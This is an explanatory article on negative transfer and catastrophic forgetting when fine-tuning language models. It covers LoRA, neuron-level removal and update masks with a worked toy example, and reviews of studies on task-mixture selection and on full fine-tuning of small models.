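# Negative transfer in fine-tuning language models, and masking the neurons that cause harm

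## Fine-tuning, negative transfer and two kinds of mask

Fine-tuning is the further training of a pre-trained language model on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as legal questions with their answers. Training a model from scratch is expensive, and a model that has already learned from general text needs far fewer examples to learn a particular task. Fine-tuning usually works, but it can lower the model's accuracy on tasks outside the new dataset, and sometimes on the task the dataset was meant to teach. Negative transfer occurs when training on one task, called the source task, lowers performance on the task being measured, called the target task, relative to some stated baseline.

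Some remedies mask part of the network. A mask is a list of neurons or individual weights. A removal mask sets everything on its list to zero whenever the model runs. An update mask leaves everything on its list in use but prevents training from changing it.

### Pre-training, full fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During pre-training, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. A number called the loss measures how far the predictions are from the actual text, and it is higher when they are worse. For every weight, the training algorithm computes a gradient, which is how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning runs the same procedure on new data,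 starting from the pre-trained weights.

In full fine-tuning every weight may change. That is costly to store as well as to compute, since each new task produces another complete copy of the model, 175 billion parameters in the case of GPT-3. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper scheme, low-rank adaptation. Take a pre-trained weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, so that the layer works with

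W = W₀ + BA

up to a constant scaling factor. The rank r is small, often in single digits. For a square matrix 4,096 wide, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers; LoRA with r = 8 adjusts 65,536, or 0.4% of that. B starts at zero, so BA is zero too and training begins from exactly the pre-trained model. Afterwards the user can add BA into W₀ and store a single matrix, or subtract it again to get W₀ back.

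A model fine-tuned with LoRA can lose abilities even though W₀ is frozen, because the layer multiplies its input by W₀ + BA, and BA can change every entry of that sum. Subtracting BA restores the old model exactly, but it also removes the new skill.

### What a neuron computes

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, alternates attention layers, which move information between words, with feed-forward layers, which process the vector at each word position separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, put the feed-forward share at two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. They write the output of such a layer as a sum over its neurons. Leaving out bias terms:

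FF(x) = f(x·k₁) v₁ + f(x·k₂) v₂ + … + f(x·kₘ) vₘ

Neuron i is one term of this sum. It has a vector of incoming weights kᵢ, its key, and a vector of outgoing weights vᵢ, its value. The dot product x·kᵢ measures how well the input matches the key. The function f is then applied to this number. In the simplest case f is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation, which is multiplied by vᵢ and added to the output. The model that Geva and colleagues examined has 4,096 neurons in each of 16 layers and uses vectors of 1,024 numbers, so each neuron has 2,048 weights.

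Recent models use a gated variant called SwiGLU. Each neuron gets another incoming vector gᵢ, and its activation becomes (x·gᵢ) times a smoothed version of ReLU applied to x·kᵢ (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*). The output is still a sum over neurons, so masking a neuron means the same thing in old and new models.

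A layer with three neurons is enough to show the arithmetic. In this invented example, the layer helps label words as common or proper nouns. Its input is two numbers. The first is 1 if the word begins with a capital and 0 if not, and the second is 1 if the word follows "the" and 0 if not. The output is two scores, the first for common noun and the second for proper noun.

| Neuron | Key | Value | Active when |
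|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | the word has a capital |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | the word follows "the" |
| 3 | (−2, 1) | (2, 0) | the word follows "the" and has no capital |

Now suppose someone writes "won the Award" in a social media post. The input is (1, 1), the three dot products are 2, 1 and −1, and after ReLU the activations are 2, 1 and 0. The output is 2 × (0, 1) + 1 × (1, 0) + 0 × (2, 0) = (1, 2). Proper noun gets the higher score, which is wrong. For "Washington" with no article before it, the input is (1, 0), only neuron 1 is active, and the output (0, 2) is right.

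Real inputs are not labeled so clearly, and a single neuron in a real model seldom determines the answer. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons, and that in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differs from that of every neuron in it. Deleting one neuron therefore changes the combined output of many, and the effect is hard to predict from that neuron's own value vector.

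### Choosing a baseline

Whether a result counts as negative transfer depends on the baseline. For example, a pre-trained model fine-tuned on translation and arithmetic together might answer 70% of a set of arithmetic questions correctly. This score and those below are invented.

| Baseline | Its arithmetic score | Fine-tuned model's difference | Negative transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The untuned pre-trained model | 55% | +15 | No |
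| The same network trained from scratch on the arithmetic data | 40% | +30 | No |
| The pre-trained model fine-tuned on arithmetic alone | 74% | −4 | Yes |

Only a comparison with the model trained on the arithmetic-only mixture isolates the effect of the translation data. The untuned model lacks both the translation data and the arithmetic data, so the gain from training on arithmetic hides any loss caused by translation. A model trained from scratch lacks the pre-training and, here, the translation data as well.

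Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, turned this into a definition. Let S be the source data, T the target data and A a learning algorithm. A(S, T) is the model that A produces from both datasets, and A(∅, T) the model that the same algorithm produces without the source data. The risk R is the expected loss on the target task, so higher is worse. Negative transfer occurs when

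R(A(S, T)) > R(A(∅, T))

and the difference between the two sides is the negative transfer gap. The algorithm has to be the same on both sides. If one compared A(S, T) with the best model that any method could build from T alone, a weak algorithm would show "negative transfer" even if it ignored the source data entirely. Letting the algorithm vary freely on both sides fails in the opposite way: some algorithm can always discard S, so the best method with source data is never worse than the best without it, and negative transfer could not exist.

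The definition doesn't specify what S is in fine-tuning. If S is the pre-training text, the baseline is a model trained from scratch, and if S is one part of the fine-tuning data, the baseline is a model fine-tuned on the mixture without that part. The second case matters more as developers train on many tasks at once. For instance, *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) studies transfer among eight task types in an instruction-tuning mixture, a dataset of instructions paired with responses.

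The same source data can also help or harm depending on how much labelled target data is available, because the baseline changes. Wang and colleagues trained image classifiers on product photographs from Amazon and tested them on camera photographs of the same 31 kinds of object, varying how much of the camera training data was labelled. With no labels, a model that used only camera photographs scored about 2.5%, roughly chance, and adding the Amazon photographs raised accuracy by 73.7 points. The gain was 28.4 points with 10% labelled and 1.5 points with 30%. With half labelled, adding the Amazon photographs lowered accuracy by 4.6 points. Accuracy with the Amazon photographs rose throughout, from 76.2% to 84.5%, but the gain became a loss because the camera-only model improved faster, to about 89%. A team with plenty of its own labelled data therefore has more reason to suspect its source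 data than a team with almost none. These were image models, most of them starting from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, but the reasoning is not specific to images.

Negative transfer in pre-trained language models is usually measured against the untuned model, because that is what a user would otherwise deploy. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) reports a clear case. Training only on intent routing (sorting a user's request into one of a list of categories) cut accuracy on a broad benchmark from 81.4% to 74.9%, as the tuned model became far too ready to answer "yes". Adding balanced reasoning data to the training set brought accuracy back to its starting level, which indicates that the narrow dataset caused the drop, rather than fine-tuning as such.

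Researchers need to state the target as carefully as the baseline, because the same fine-tuning can hurt one target and help another. In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026), one fine-tuning recipe for Bangladeshi legal exams lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's mean score in English from 38.2 to 32.3 and raised it in Bangla from 15.7 to 17.3. It also cut the share of Bangla exam answers written in English from 44.7% to 0.7%. An average score over both languages would show a small loss and hide the larger drop in English, the gain in Bangla and the change in answer language.

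### Two directions of harm

The idea of harmful transfer predates computers. In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles, then tested them on other shapes and found that the improvement carried over only partly. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice transfers between tasks where they share identical elements, and that improving one mental function may even injure another.

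Training a neural network on a new task can make it worse at tasks it has already learned. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one until it got them all right, and then trained it on the sums that involve adding two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that the network's accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of new training, to 1% after five more rounds, and to zero by the fifteenth. This happened because the network stores everything in one set of shared weights, so a training step that improves the new answers also changes the weights on which the old answers depend. McCloskey and Cohen tried freezing some of the connections, an early update mask, but this did not solve the problem.

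French's review reports that a network that seems to have lost a set of associations can sometimes relearn them very quickly, so a score of zero does not prove that the weights hold no trace of them. It also reports that in domains with a lot of internal regularity, such as language, a network pre-trained on a random sample of the domain showed no catastrophic interference in later learning. Large language models are pre-trained on a much larger scale, but fine-tuning still damages some of their abilities, so pre-training has only partly prevented interference.

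Old knowledge can hurt performance on a new task, as when a driver used to a manual gearbox stamps on a clutch that is not there. New training can also damage abilities the model already had, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1994) keeps the two apart, using "negative transfer" only for the harm that earlier adaptation does in a new setting. Writing on language models uses the term more loosely. *The Fine-Tuning Trap* (2026) defines it as a decline "on a target task or general benchmarks after fine-tuning", often to below the untuned model, which covers both kinds of harm. This broader usage is defensible, because forgetting counts as negative transfer if the fine-tuning dataset is treated as the source, an old ability as the target, and the untuned model as the baseline. But the two harms need different fixes, and readers may not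 be able to tell which one a paper has fixed if it reports only "negative transfer".

A defence against forgetting can make negative transfer worse. In *Catastrophic Forgetting Meets Negative Transfer*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned an image network on photographs of indoor scenes, using between 15% and 100% of the training set. They compared ordinary weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, with a penalty that pulls them towards their pre-trained values, a standard defence against forgetting. The second penalty led to more errors on the new task, especially when training data was scarce, because it also preserved knowledge that did not suit indoor scenes. Chen and colleagues use "forgetting" only for the loss of old knowledge that would have helped the new task, and do not examine whether the model can still do its original task.

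### Losses hidden inside a gain

A net improvement can contain a good deal of harm. Meftah, Semmar and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Supervised Domain Adaptation by Augmenting Pre-trained Models with Random Units*, trained word-labelling networks on news text and fine-tuned them on social media posts. Their baseline was the same network trained from scratch on the posts. By the usual measure transfer was positive on every English dataset. They then went through the predictions word by word and counted two things: words that the from-scratch model got wrong and the fine-tuned model got right, and words where it was the other way round. Dividing each count by the total number of words gives

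net gain = share corrected − share falsified

On one dataset for splitting posts into phrases, fine-tuning corrected about 4.7% of predictions and made about 1.7% wrong that had been right, for a net gain of about 3%. The validation set has 2,242 tokens, so these are roughly 105 corrections and 38 new errors. Meftah and colleagues call the new errors hidden negative transfer. Some of them are probably ordinary variation, since two networks trained from scratch from different random starts would also disagree on some words.

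The errors do follow a pattern, though, which traces back to the news text. Newspapers seldom capitalise a word mid-sentence unless it is a name, but people posting online capitalise other words freely. The fine-tuned models labelled "Award", "Charity" and "Night" as proper nouns, and mistook "wont" ("won't" without its apostrophe) for an ordinary verb. Before fine-tuning, one neuron responded most strongly to names such as "George" and "Washington". During fine-tuning, it responded most strongly to capitalised words in general, including "Man" and "Father". Neuron 1 in the three-neuron layer is a simplified, exaggerated version of this neuron. These models were LSTM networks, an older design than the transformer, with about 200 neurons in the layer studied. A capital-letter neuron would probably be harder to find in a model with billions of weights, but the same counting method can be used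 on any model.

Meftah and colleagues left the biased neurons unmasked, added randomly initialised ones beside them, and trained both groups together. This raised accuracy further on all their datasets.

### Removal masks and update masks

The three-neuron layer gets "the Award" wrong and "Washington" right. A removal mask on neuron 1 deletes that neuron's term from the sum, without training or changing any other weight. Neuron 1 caused the error on "the Award", so that output becomes (1, 0), which is correct. It was also the only neuron that contributed to the right answer for "Washington", so that output becomes (0, 0), which is no answer.

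Training can fix "the Award" instead. This example changes only the value vectors, to keep the arithmetic short. With a standard loss and a step size of 0.5, one training step changes each neuron's scores by half its activation times the probability that the layer gives to the wrong label. The common-noun score rises by that amount and the proper-noun score falls by it. The probability is 0.73 at the start, so neuron 1, with activation 2, moves from (0, 1) to (0.73, 0.27), and neuron 2, with activation 1, moves from (1, 0) to (1.37, −0.37). Neuron 3 is inactive and does not change. The layer now labels "the Award" correctly by a wide margin, but this one step on one example has also caused forgetting, because the layer now labels "Washington" as a common noun.

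An update mask on neuron 1 prevents that. The neuron keeps its weights and stays in use, and only neuron 2's weights change. One step is no longer enough, but after two steps both words are right.

| State of the layer | "the Award" (common noun) | "Washington" (proper noun) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | (1, 2), wrong | (0, 2), right |
| Neuron 1 removed, no training | (1, 0), right | (0, 0), undecided |
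| One training step, no mask | (2.83, 0.17), right | (1.46, 0.54), wrong |
| Two training steps, neuron 1 frozen | (1.65, 1.35), right | (0, 2), right |

A removal mask acts when the model runs, and it can be made after training is finished. It suits cases where old knowledge hurts a new task, because it removes that knowledge, but it is a poor remedy for forgetting. Removing neuron 1 after the unmasked training step would cancel its wrong contribution on "Washington" but would not restore the old value (0, 1). LoRA is a partial exception, since zeroing an entry of the product BA, rather than of W, returns that weight to its pre-trained value.

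An update mask acts during training, so it has to be in place before the damage occurs. It suits cases where new training hurts old abilities. It does not correct old knowledge that misleads the model on the new task, and may entrench it. In the example, the frozen neuron 1 keeps pushing the layer's output toward "proper noun" on "the Award", and the other neurons have to counteract it. Chen and colleagues measured the same trade-off using a method that gently pulls weights toward their old values, whereas an update mask freezes the selected weights completely.

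A layer's behaviour can still change when some of its weights are frozen. The newspaper "The Guardian" gives this layer the same input as "the Award", (1, 1). The layer labelled "The Guardian" correctly before fine-tuning but wrongly afterwards because neuron 2 changed, even though neuron 1 stayed the same. In a deep network, changes in earlier layers also alter a frozen neuron's inputs.

In a real model, the hard part is choosing which neurons or weights to mask. Most methods rank them by an attribution score, an estimate of how much each contributes to a chosen output or loss. One way to compute this score is integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as a neuron's activation rises from zero to its actual value. For update masks, another option is to look for gradient conflict, where two tasks would push the same weight in opposite directions. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes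 and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) uses attribution to choose an update mask. Across 24 pairs of tasks, the more of their 400 highest-scoring components two tasks shared, the more fine-tuning on one tended to lower performance on the other. Freezing the shared components and training the rest recovered part of the lost performance.

Partial recovery is evidence that the shared components matter, but freezing any large set of weights limits how far training can move the model from its starting point, which may by itself preserve some old ability. A random control tests for this by applying the same intervention to the same number of randomly chosen neurons or weights. A mask that does no better than its random control has not identified the neurons or weights that cause the harm, even if it preserves a lot of accuracy.

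## Training tasks that lower accuracy on other tasks

Developers who adapt a language model to a specialised field usually train it on several types of task at once, such as definitions, multiple-choice questions and explanations. In *A helps B while B hurts A* (September 2026), Siboni and Rostami found that some task types lowered accuracy on others, and that the effect of one task on another often differed from the effect in the opposite direction. Because of this, two common rules for choosing task types failed in their tests: adding as many as possible, and favouring those most similar to the task that matters.

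Earlier studies had measured transfer by fine-tuning a model on a source task and then on the target. In *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020) tested 110 pairs of tasks on RoBERTa. Three of their eleven source tasks lowered the average target score by 7 to 10 points, which they suspected was partly because the model forgot some of its pre-training. In *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020) covered 33 tasks and predicted the best sources from a similarity score. That score is the same in both directions, so it cannot represent a pair in which the first task helps the second but the second hurts the first.

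### The design

Siboni and Rostami used GPT-5-mini to write eight types of questions and answers from passages in a neuroscience corpus: definitions, fill-in-the-blank items, multiple choice with one right option, multiple choice with several, matching terms to definitions, causal explanations, critiques of a study's methods, and multi-hop questions, which require combining two pieces of evidence. In every run, they trained a LoRA on 6,000 examples, split equally among the task types in the mixture, so a mixture of six types had 1,000 examples of each.

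The target is left out of the training mixture, so its score reflects only the effect of the other types. To spread the mixtures evenly, Siboni and Rostami withheld two types at a time, arranged the other six in a ring, and trained on every group of one to five adjacent types and once on all six. Four of these designs gave 94 distinct mixtures. For each of the three reasoning targets (causal explanations, critiques and multi-hop questions), 53 of the mixtures leave it out. They did this on Qwen3-32B and Mistral-24B, ran a smaller version on four Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and repeated the full design on a second corpus, from PubMed. In total, they did 751 fine-tuning runs.

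### Accuracy as a sum of source effects

For each target, Siboni and Rostami fitted a simple additive model:

accuracy on target = a + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + β₇z₇

Here z is 1 if a source is in the mixture and 0 otherwise, a is a constant, and β is the change in accuracy from adding that source. The transfer map is the table of β values for every pair of source and target.

Most of the published coefficients are centred, meaning that the average of the seven coefficients for a target has been subtracted from each. A negative centred coefficient therefore means that a source is worse for the target than the average source. Only a negative uncentred coefficient means that the source lowers accuracy compared with leaving it out. On Qwen3-32B, for example, critiques have a centred effect of −2.4 points on causal explanations, but the average source adds 2.4 points to that target, so the uncentred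 effect of critiques is about zero.

For multi-hop questions the average is close to zero (−0.17), and centring makes little difference:

| Source, Qwen3-32B | Centred effect on multi-hop questions | Uncentred |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | +5.27 | +5.10 |
| Causal explanations | +2.55 | +2.38 |
| Fill-in-the-blank | +1.27 | +1.10 |
| Matching | +0.75 | +0.58 |
| Multiple choice, one answer | −0.03 | −0.20 |
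| Multiple choice, several answers | −0.09 | −0.26 |
| Critiques | −9.72 | −9.89 |

The selection rule keeps the sources with positive uncentred coefficients, which here are the top four. Their coefficients add up to 5.10 + 2.38 + 1.10 + 0.58 = 9.16. The equal mixture contains all seven sources, whose coefficients add up to −1.19. The constant a cancels, so the predicted gain from switching to the selected mixture is 9.16 − (−1.19) = 10.35 points, of which 9.89 comes from removing critiques. Siboni and Rostami recorded a prediction of 9.92 before training either mixture, using a fit that counted repeated runs separately. The measured gain over three random seeds was 11.9 points, with a 95% interval from 7.0 to 16.8. The equal mixture reached 22% on multi-hop questions and the selected one 34%.

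They made eight such predictions across the two corpora. The average error was 2.3 points, compared with 6.2 for a forecast of no change. Six of the eight selections raised accuracy, by up to 13.8 points. The other two, both for causal explanations, scored about one point below the equal mixture, although the map had predicted small gains. Neither loss is distinguishable from zero.

An additive model leaves out the interactions that exist between sources. On Qwen3-32B, it explained about 77% of the variation among mixtures not used to fit it. Adding a term for every pair of sources raised this to 84%, but did not consistently lead to better selections.

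### Asymmetric effects

Training on definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.3 points, but training on multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points (1.9 uncentred). Training on critiques lowered accuracy on multi-hop questions by 9.7 points, while training on multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on critiques by 3.9. The effects in the two directions differed most for multi-hop questions and causal explanations, which help each other. Training on multi-hop questions raised accuracy on causal explanations by 10.7 points, and training on causal explanations raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 2.6.

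In the map, two tasks often affect each other unequally, but the effects much less often have opposite signs. On Qwen3-32B, the effects in the two directions differed by more than noise in 14 of the 28 pairs, but only three pairs had one clearly positive effect and one clearly negative effect. Mistral-24B had four such pairs, and the PubMed corpus had none. One of the three pairs on Qwen3-32B, critiques and causal explanations, also depends on centring, for the reason above. The pattern in the paper's title therefore occurs in only a minority of pairs.

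Studies that train on one source at a time find the same asymmetry. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B separately on ten datasets. Training on code raised accuracy on grade-school maths problems by 9.4 points, while training on maths lowered code accuracy by about 1 point, which may be noise. In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study with nine models, four benchmarks and eleven languages. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, was the best training source for the other benchmarks, but its own scores were the ones that fell most often when models were trained on the others.

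A selector based on similarity can't detect these effects. The one Siboni and Rostami tried included the target's most harmful source in four of eight cases. On the neuroscience corpus, it fell 7 to 10 points behind the map's selection in three of the four comparisons on multi-hop questions and critiques. *TaskWeb* (2023) measured transfer between pairs of 22 language tasks and introduced a method called TaskShop. A ranker modelled on TaskShop stayed within 3 points of the map on the same corpus. Like the map, it ranks sources by their measured effects, so measuring those effects seems to matter more than the particular formula. Each of these comparisons used one run per mixture. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* linked larger losses to overlap between the components that two tasks rely on. Like similarity, this overlap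 is symmetric, so it can't by itself explain why transfer hurts more in one direction than the other.

### Why a benefit from more tasks does not justify adding every task

Suppose accuracy rises, on average, as mixtures include more task types. It is tempting to conclude that variety is good in itself and that a developer should use everything available. Siboni and Rostami prove a short lemma that blocks this step. Add a separate bonus γ for each source in the mixture, where d is the number of sources:

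accuracy on target = a + β₁z₁ + … + β₇z₇ + γd

Because d is the sum of the z's, raising every β by 1 and lowering γ by 1 leaves the predictions for every mixture unchanged. No amount of data can therefore separate a bonus for variety from the average benefit of a source. When each source appears equally often at every mixture size, the slope of accuracy against size is the average β. A positive slope means that the average task helps, but one of the tasks could still do a lot of harm.

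Adding critiques to a six-source training mixture lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on multi-hop questions from 32.1% to 22.0%. Accuracy had averaged 24.7% for mixtures of one source, so the trend from one source to six suggested that a seventh would help a little more.

The lemma may also explain why studies of mixture size disagree. *SMART* (2024) cites earlier reports of steady gains from adding tasks, but found that performance peaks after a few representative ones. *Empirical Analysis of Task Mixture Effects in Small-scale Instruction Tuning* (Jung and Jung, 2026) compared 51 mixtures of five tasks and found that one or two tasks worked best with little data and three worked best with more. If the slope is the average effect of the tasks the researchers included, studies that use different tasks need not agree.

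### Displacement or damage

The coefficient of −9.9 doesn't show that critiques do harm. The total number of training examples is fixed, so adding one source leaves fewer examples from the others. Critiques could therefore have a negative coefficient even if they were merely useless, because they would replace useful examples. Each source contributes 857 examples to the equal mixture, while each source kept in the selected mixture for multi-hop questions contributes 1,500. Dropping critiques and the two kinds of multiple choice thus gives the model 75% more definitions and causal explanations.

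Having fewer examples from the other sources is unlikely to explain most of the loss. Adding critiques to the six-source mixture cut each of the original sources from 1,000 examples to 857, and accuracy fell by 10 points. Cutting the four useful sources from 1,500 examples each to 1,000, to make room for the two kinds of multiple choice, had lowered accuracy by only about 2 points, so a much smaller cut probably would not lower it by 10. Siboni and Rostami did not test this directly by removing the critiques without replacing them. They also did not match the passages used for each task type, which overlap only partly, so some of the difference could come from what the passages cover.

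In one experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained on definitions and critiques in two consecutive blocks, with the same examples in either order, so neither kind of data displaced the other. Accuracy on multi-hop questions was 9.6 points higher when definitions came last than when critiques did. The gap was 8.2 points on the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 9.6 on the 8-billion one. The usual schedule lowers the learning rate towards the end of training, which weakens the effect of the last block. With a constant rate, the gap on the 4-billion model grew to 15.1 points. Later training on critiques evidently overrode something the model had learned from definitions.

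Siboni and Rostami predicted that putting the more helpful source last would always be better, but of the five pairs of sources in their main test, only this pair confirmed it. When the sources were definitions and several-answer multiple choice and the target was causal explanations, putting the more helpful source last was worse by 5.5 points.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) similarly holds the amount of data fixed. It inserts the same number of examples of a task into a training run, in either closely or widely spaced batches. The model had a higher loss on the task when the batches were widely spaced. Since the number of examples was the same, the updates between batches must have undone some of the learning.

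Training on one source at a time displaces no other examples, and the results can be compared with the untuned model. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that such training lowered scores by at least one point in 11.4% of cases where the target was a different task in the same language, though the average effect was a gain of 0.8 points. Krishna and colleagues report much larger drops. For example, training on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, cut accuracy on Flipkart product reviews from 63.6% to 5.9%.

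A score of 5.9% is far below what guessing among a few sentiment labels would give. The model had probably learned the wrong answering habits rather than lost the ability to tell a happy customer from an angry one. Krishna and colleagues found further evidence of this when they trained on the Flipkart reviews twice, once with about 20% negative reviews and once with 50%. Accuracy on film reviews was 77.2% after the first and 57.8% after the second, although only the proportions of the labels had changed.

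The order of training data can also lower measured accuracy by changing which convention a model follows. In *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, Chen (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems that followed two incompatible but correct conventions, and varied only the arrangement of the data. Across twelve arrangements, the total correct under either convention stayed constant to within 9.7%, but the share of correct answers that followed one convention ranged from 4% to 87%. A test that accepted only that convention would therefore have shown a large drop in accuracy under some arrangements.

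Most of the loss on multi-hop questions is therefore not due to displacement, but the model may not have lost ability either. The model trained on the equal mixture still scored slightly above the untuned model on these questions, so the critiques cancelled most, but not all, of what the other sources had taught. They might have done this by changing how the model words its answers, since the scoring rule is sensitive to wording.

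### What the scoring rule measures

The grading was fully automatic. For the open-ended tasks, the rule converts the model's answer and GPT-5-mini's reference answer into embeddings, vectors that lie close together when two texts have similar meanings. An answer counts as correct if its similarity to the reference reaches 0.85, either for the whole text or averaged over sentences. The two measures are identical when both texts are a single sentence, so longer answers get two chances to pass.

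The choice of training mixture changed the length of the answers, in one case drastically. When Mistral-24B wrote critiques, 94.4% of its answers were longer than one sentence after training on the equal mixture, compared with 0.2% after training on the selected mixture. The selected mixture scored 8.6 points higher across all answers, but 0.1 points lower across single-sentence answers only. The second figure is unreliable because the model trained on the equal mixture wrote so few single-sentence answers. Still, the difference in length may explain some or all of the 8.6-point advantage.

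The gains on multi-hop questions are more robust. Among single-sentence answers, they were 11.4 points on Qwen3-32B and 13.2 on Mistral-24B, almost the same as over all answers. With the threshold moved to 0.80 or 0.90, the map's predictions were still much more accurate than predicting no change. However, Mistral's gain falls from 13.8 points to 4.8 if the rule uses only the sentence average. The Qwen3-32B result is therefore more secure, though a human evaluation would be needed to distinguish worse answers from those merely worded less like GPT-5-mini's.

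### Across sizes, families and corpora

The map barely depended on model size. Maps fitted separately at 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters correlated with the map for the 32-billion-parameter model at 0.76 to 0.92. At every size, training on definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 4.4 to 5.8 points, and training on critiques lowered it by 9.3 to 11.6. This is a little surprising because *Why Larger Models Learn More* argues that larger models retain rare tasks better because updates from other tasks interfere with them less. By that reasoning, the harm from critiques should shrink as models grow. It did not shrink between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, so a shortage of capacity is probably not the cause.

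Siboni and Rostami also trained the smaller models on the mixtures chosen with the 32-billion-parameter model's map, without refitting the map. These mixtures beat the equal mixture in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 4.4 points on average. Refitting the map at each size raised the gain to 6.5 points and took 24 runs, or 11 to 16 GPU-hours. Probing a small model first seems a sensible way to save compute for a team that plans to train a large one.

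The maps for Qwen3-32B and Mistral-24B correlated at 0.88 on the reasoning targets, so the pattern is not limited to one model family either. It did change with the corpus, and the PubMed map correlated at 0.55 with the Qwen map and 0.28 with the Mistral map. Critiques were still the worst source for multi-hop questions, but training on multi-hop questions no longer lowered accuracy on critiques, and the rule kept all seven sources for critiques. The PubMed version also used less training data, split documents differently and had a test set a tenth of the size, so the change in subject matter may not explain the difference. Either way, a map made on one corpus can't be relied on for another.

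### What the other tasks lose

Across the eight comparisons, the mixture selected for one target task scored 2.4 points below the equal mixture on the average of six other tasks. Training on only the single best source lowered that average by a further 2.7 points. In one pair of runs on Mistral-24B, the mixture selected for multi-hop questions scored 17.2 points higher than the equal mixture on those questions and 4.3 points lower on the other tasks. Some of the loss occurs because the six tasks include those that the selection leaves out of training.

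Multi-hop questions and critiques were the two targets that gained most from selection. The best mixture for multi-hop questions leaves out critiques, and on the neuroscience corpus the best mixture for critiques leaves out multi-hop questions. A team that needs both could train two LoRAs and switch between them, but it would have to know which kind of question is coming.

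## Small models that do worse after full fine-tuning

In *The Fine-Tuning Trap* (June 2026), Nair and Tao trained five small models on maths word problems and then tested them on more maths. They concluded that full fine-tuning harms models under 300 million parameters, often leaving them less accurate than before, and they recommend LoRA and similar methods instead. Models of this size matter because they can run on a phone. However, the drops in accuracy are very small, and the experiment can't show whether they came from the models' limited capacity or from poorly chosen training settings.

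### Five models trained on word problems

Nair and Tao trained each model on 10,000 problems from OrcaMath, a collection of word problems with worked solutions. They did this separately with full fine-tuning, with LoRA at rank 8, and with DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains the size of the weights separately from their direction. The learning rate, which scales how far each training step moves the weights, was 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning and ten times higher for the other two. They reasoned that LoRA's matrix B starts at zero and needs larger steps to begin learning. They do not report trying other rates. The running times for one model imply about one pass through the data, or roughly 150 steps of 64 examples.

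The test problems came from OrcaMath, GSM8K (multi-step school maths), MATH (competition problems) and SVAMP (short word problems with tricky wording). Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers for the untuned model, full fine-tuning and LoRA, in that order. DoRA scored within one point of LoRA in every cell.

| Model | OrcaMath | GSM8K | MATH | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 6.0 / 4.8 / 6.0 | 1.4 / 1.4 / 1.7 | 5.6 / 5.8 / 5.3 | 1.3 / 1.0 / 1.3 |
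| SmolLM2-360M | 11.5 / 9.2 / 14.8 | 4.2 / 3.8 / 6.5 | 6.1 / 6.0 / 6.8 | 3.5 / 2.1 / 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.0 / 35.6 / 36.0 | 35.6 / 38.6 / 39.3 | 24.3 / 22.5 / 26.0 | 2.3 / 0.0 / 1.0 |
| OLMo-1B | 7.0 / 10.4 / 6.8 | 1.2 / 4.0 / 3.5 | 5.8 / 5.1 / 5.6 | 1.3 / 3.0 / 2.7 |
| Gemma-2B | 18.5 / 24.2 / 22.1 | 15.2 / 19.8 / 18.5 | 10.1 / 11.5 / 11.2 | 12.4 / 18.2 / 16.5 |

The abstract gives the range of model sizes as 135 million to 1 billion parameters, but Gemma-2B is larger. Only one of the five models, SmolLM2-135M, has fewer than 300 million parameters.

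### Six answers out of 500

Nair and Tao do not state the number of test questions, but the 135M model's scores are consistent with 500 questions for OrcaMath and the standard test sizes for GSM8K (1,319), MATH (5,000) and SVAMP (300). If those sizes are right, full fine-tuning lowered the number of correct answers from 30 to 24 on OrcaMath and from 4 to 3 on SVAMP, left it at 19 on GSM8K, and raised it from 278 to 292 on MATH. The OrcaMath drop is 1.2 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, so the drop could easily be due to chance. Across all 7,119 questions, the untuned model answered 331 correctly, the fully fine-tuned model 338 and the LoRA model 323.

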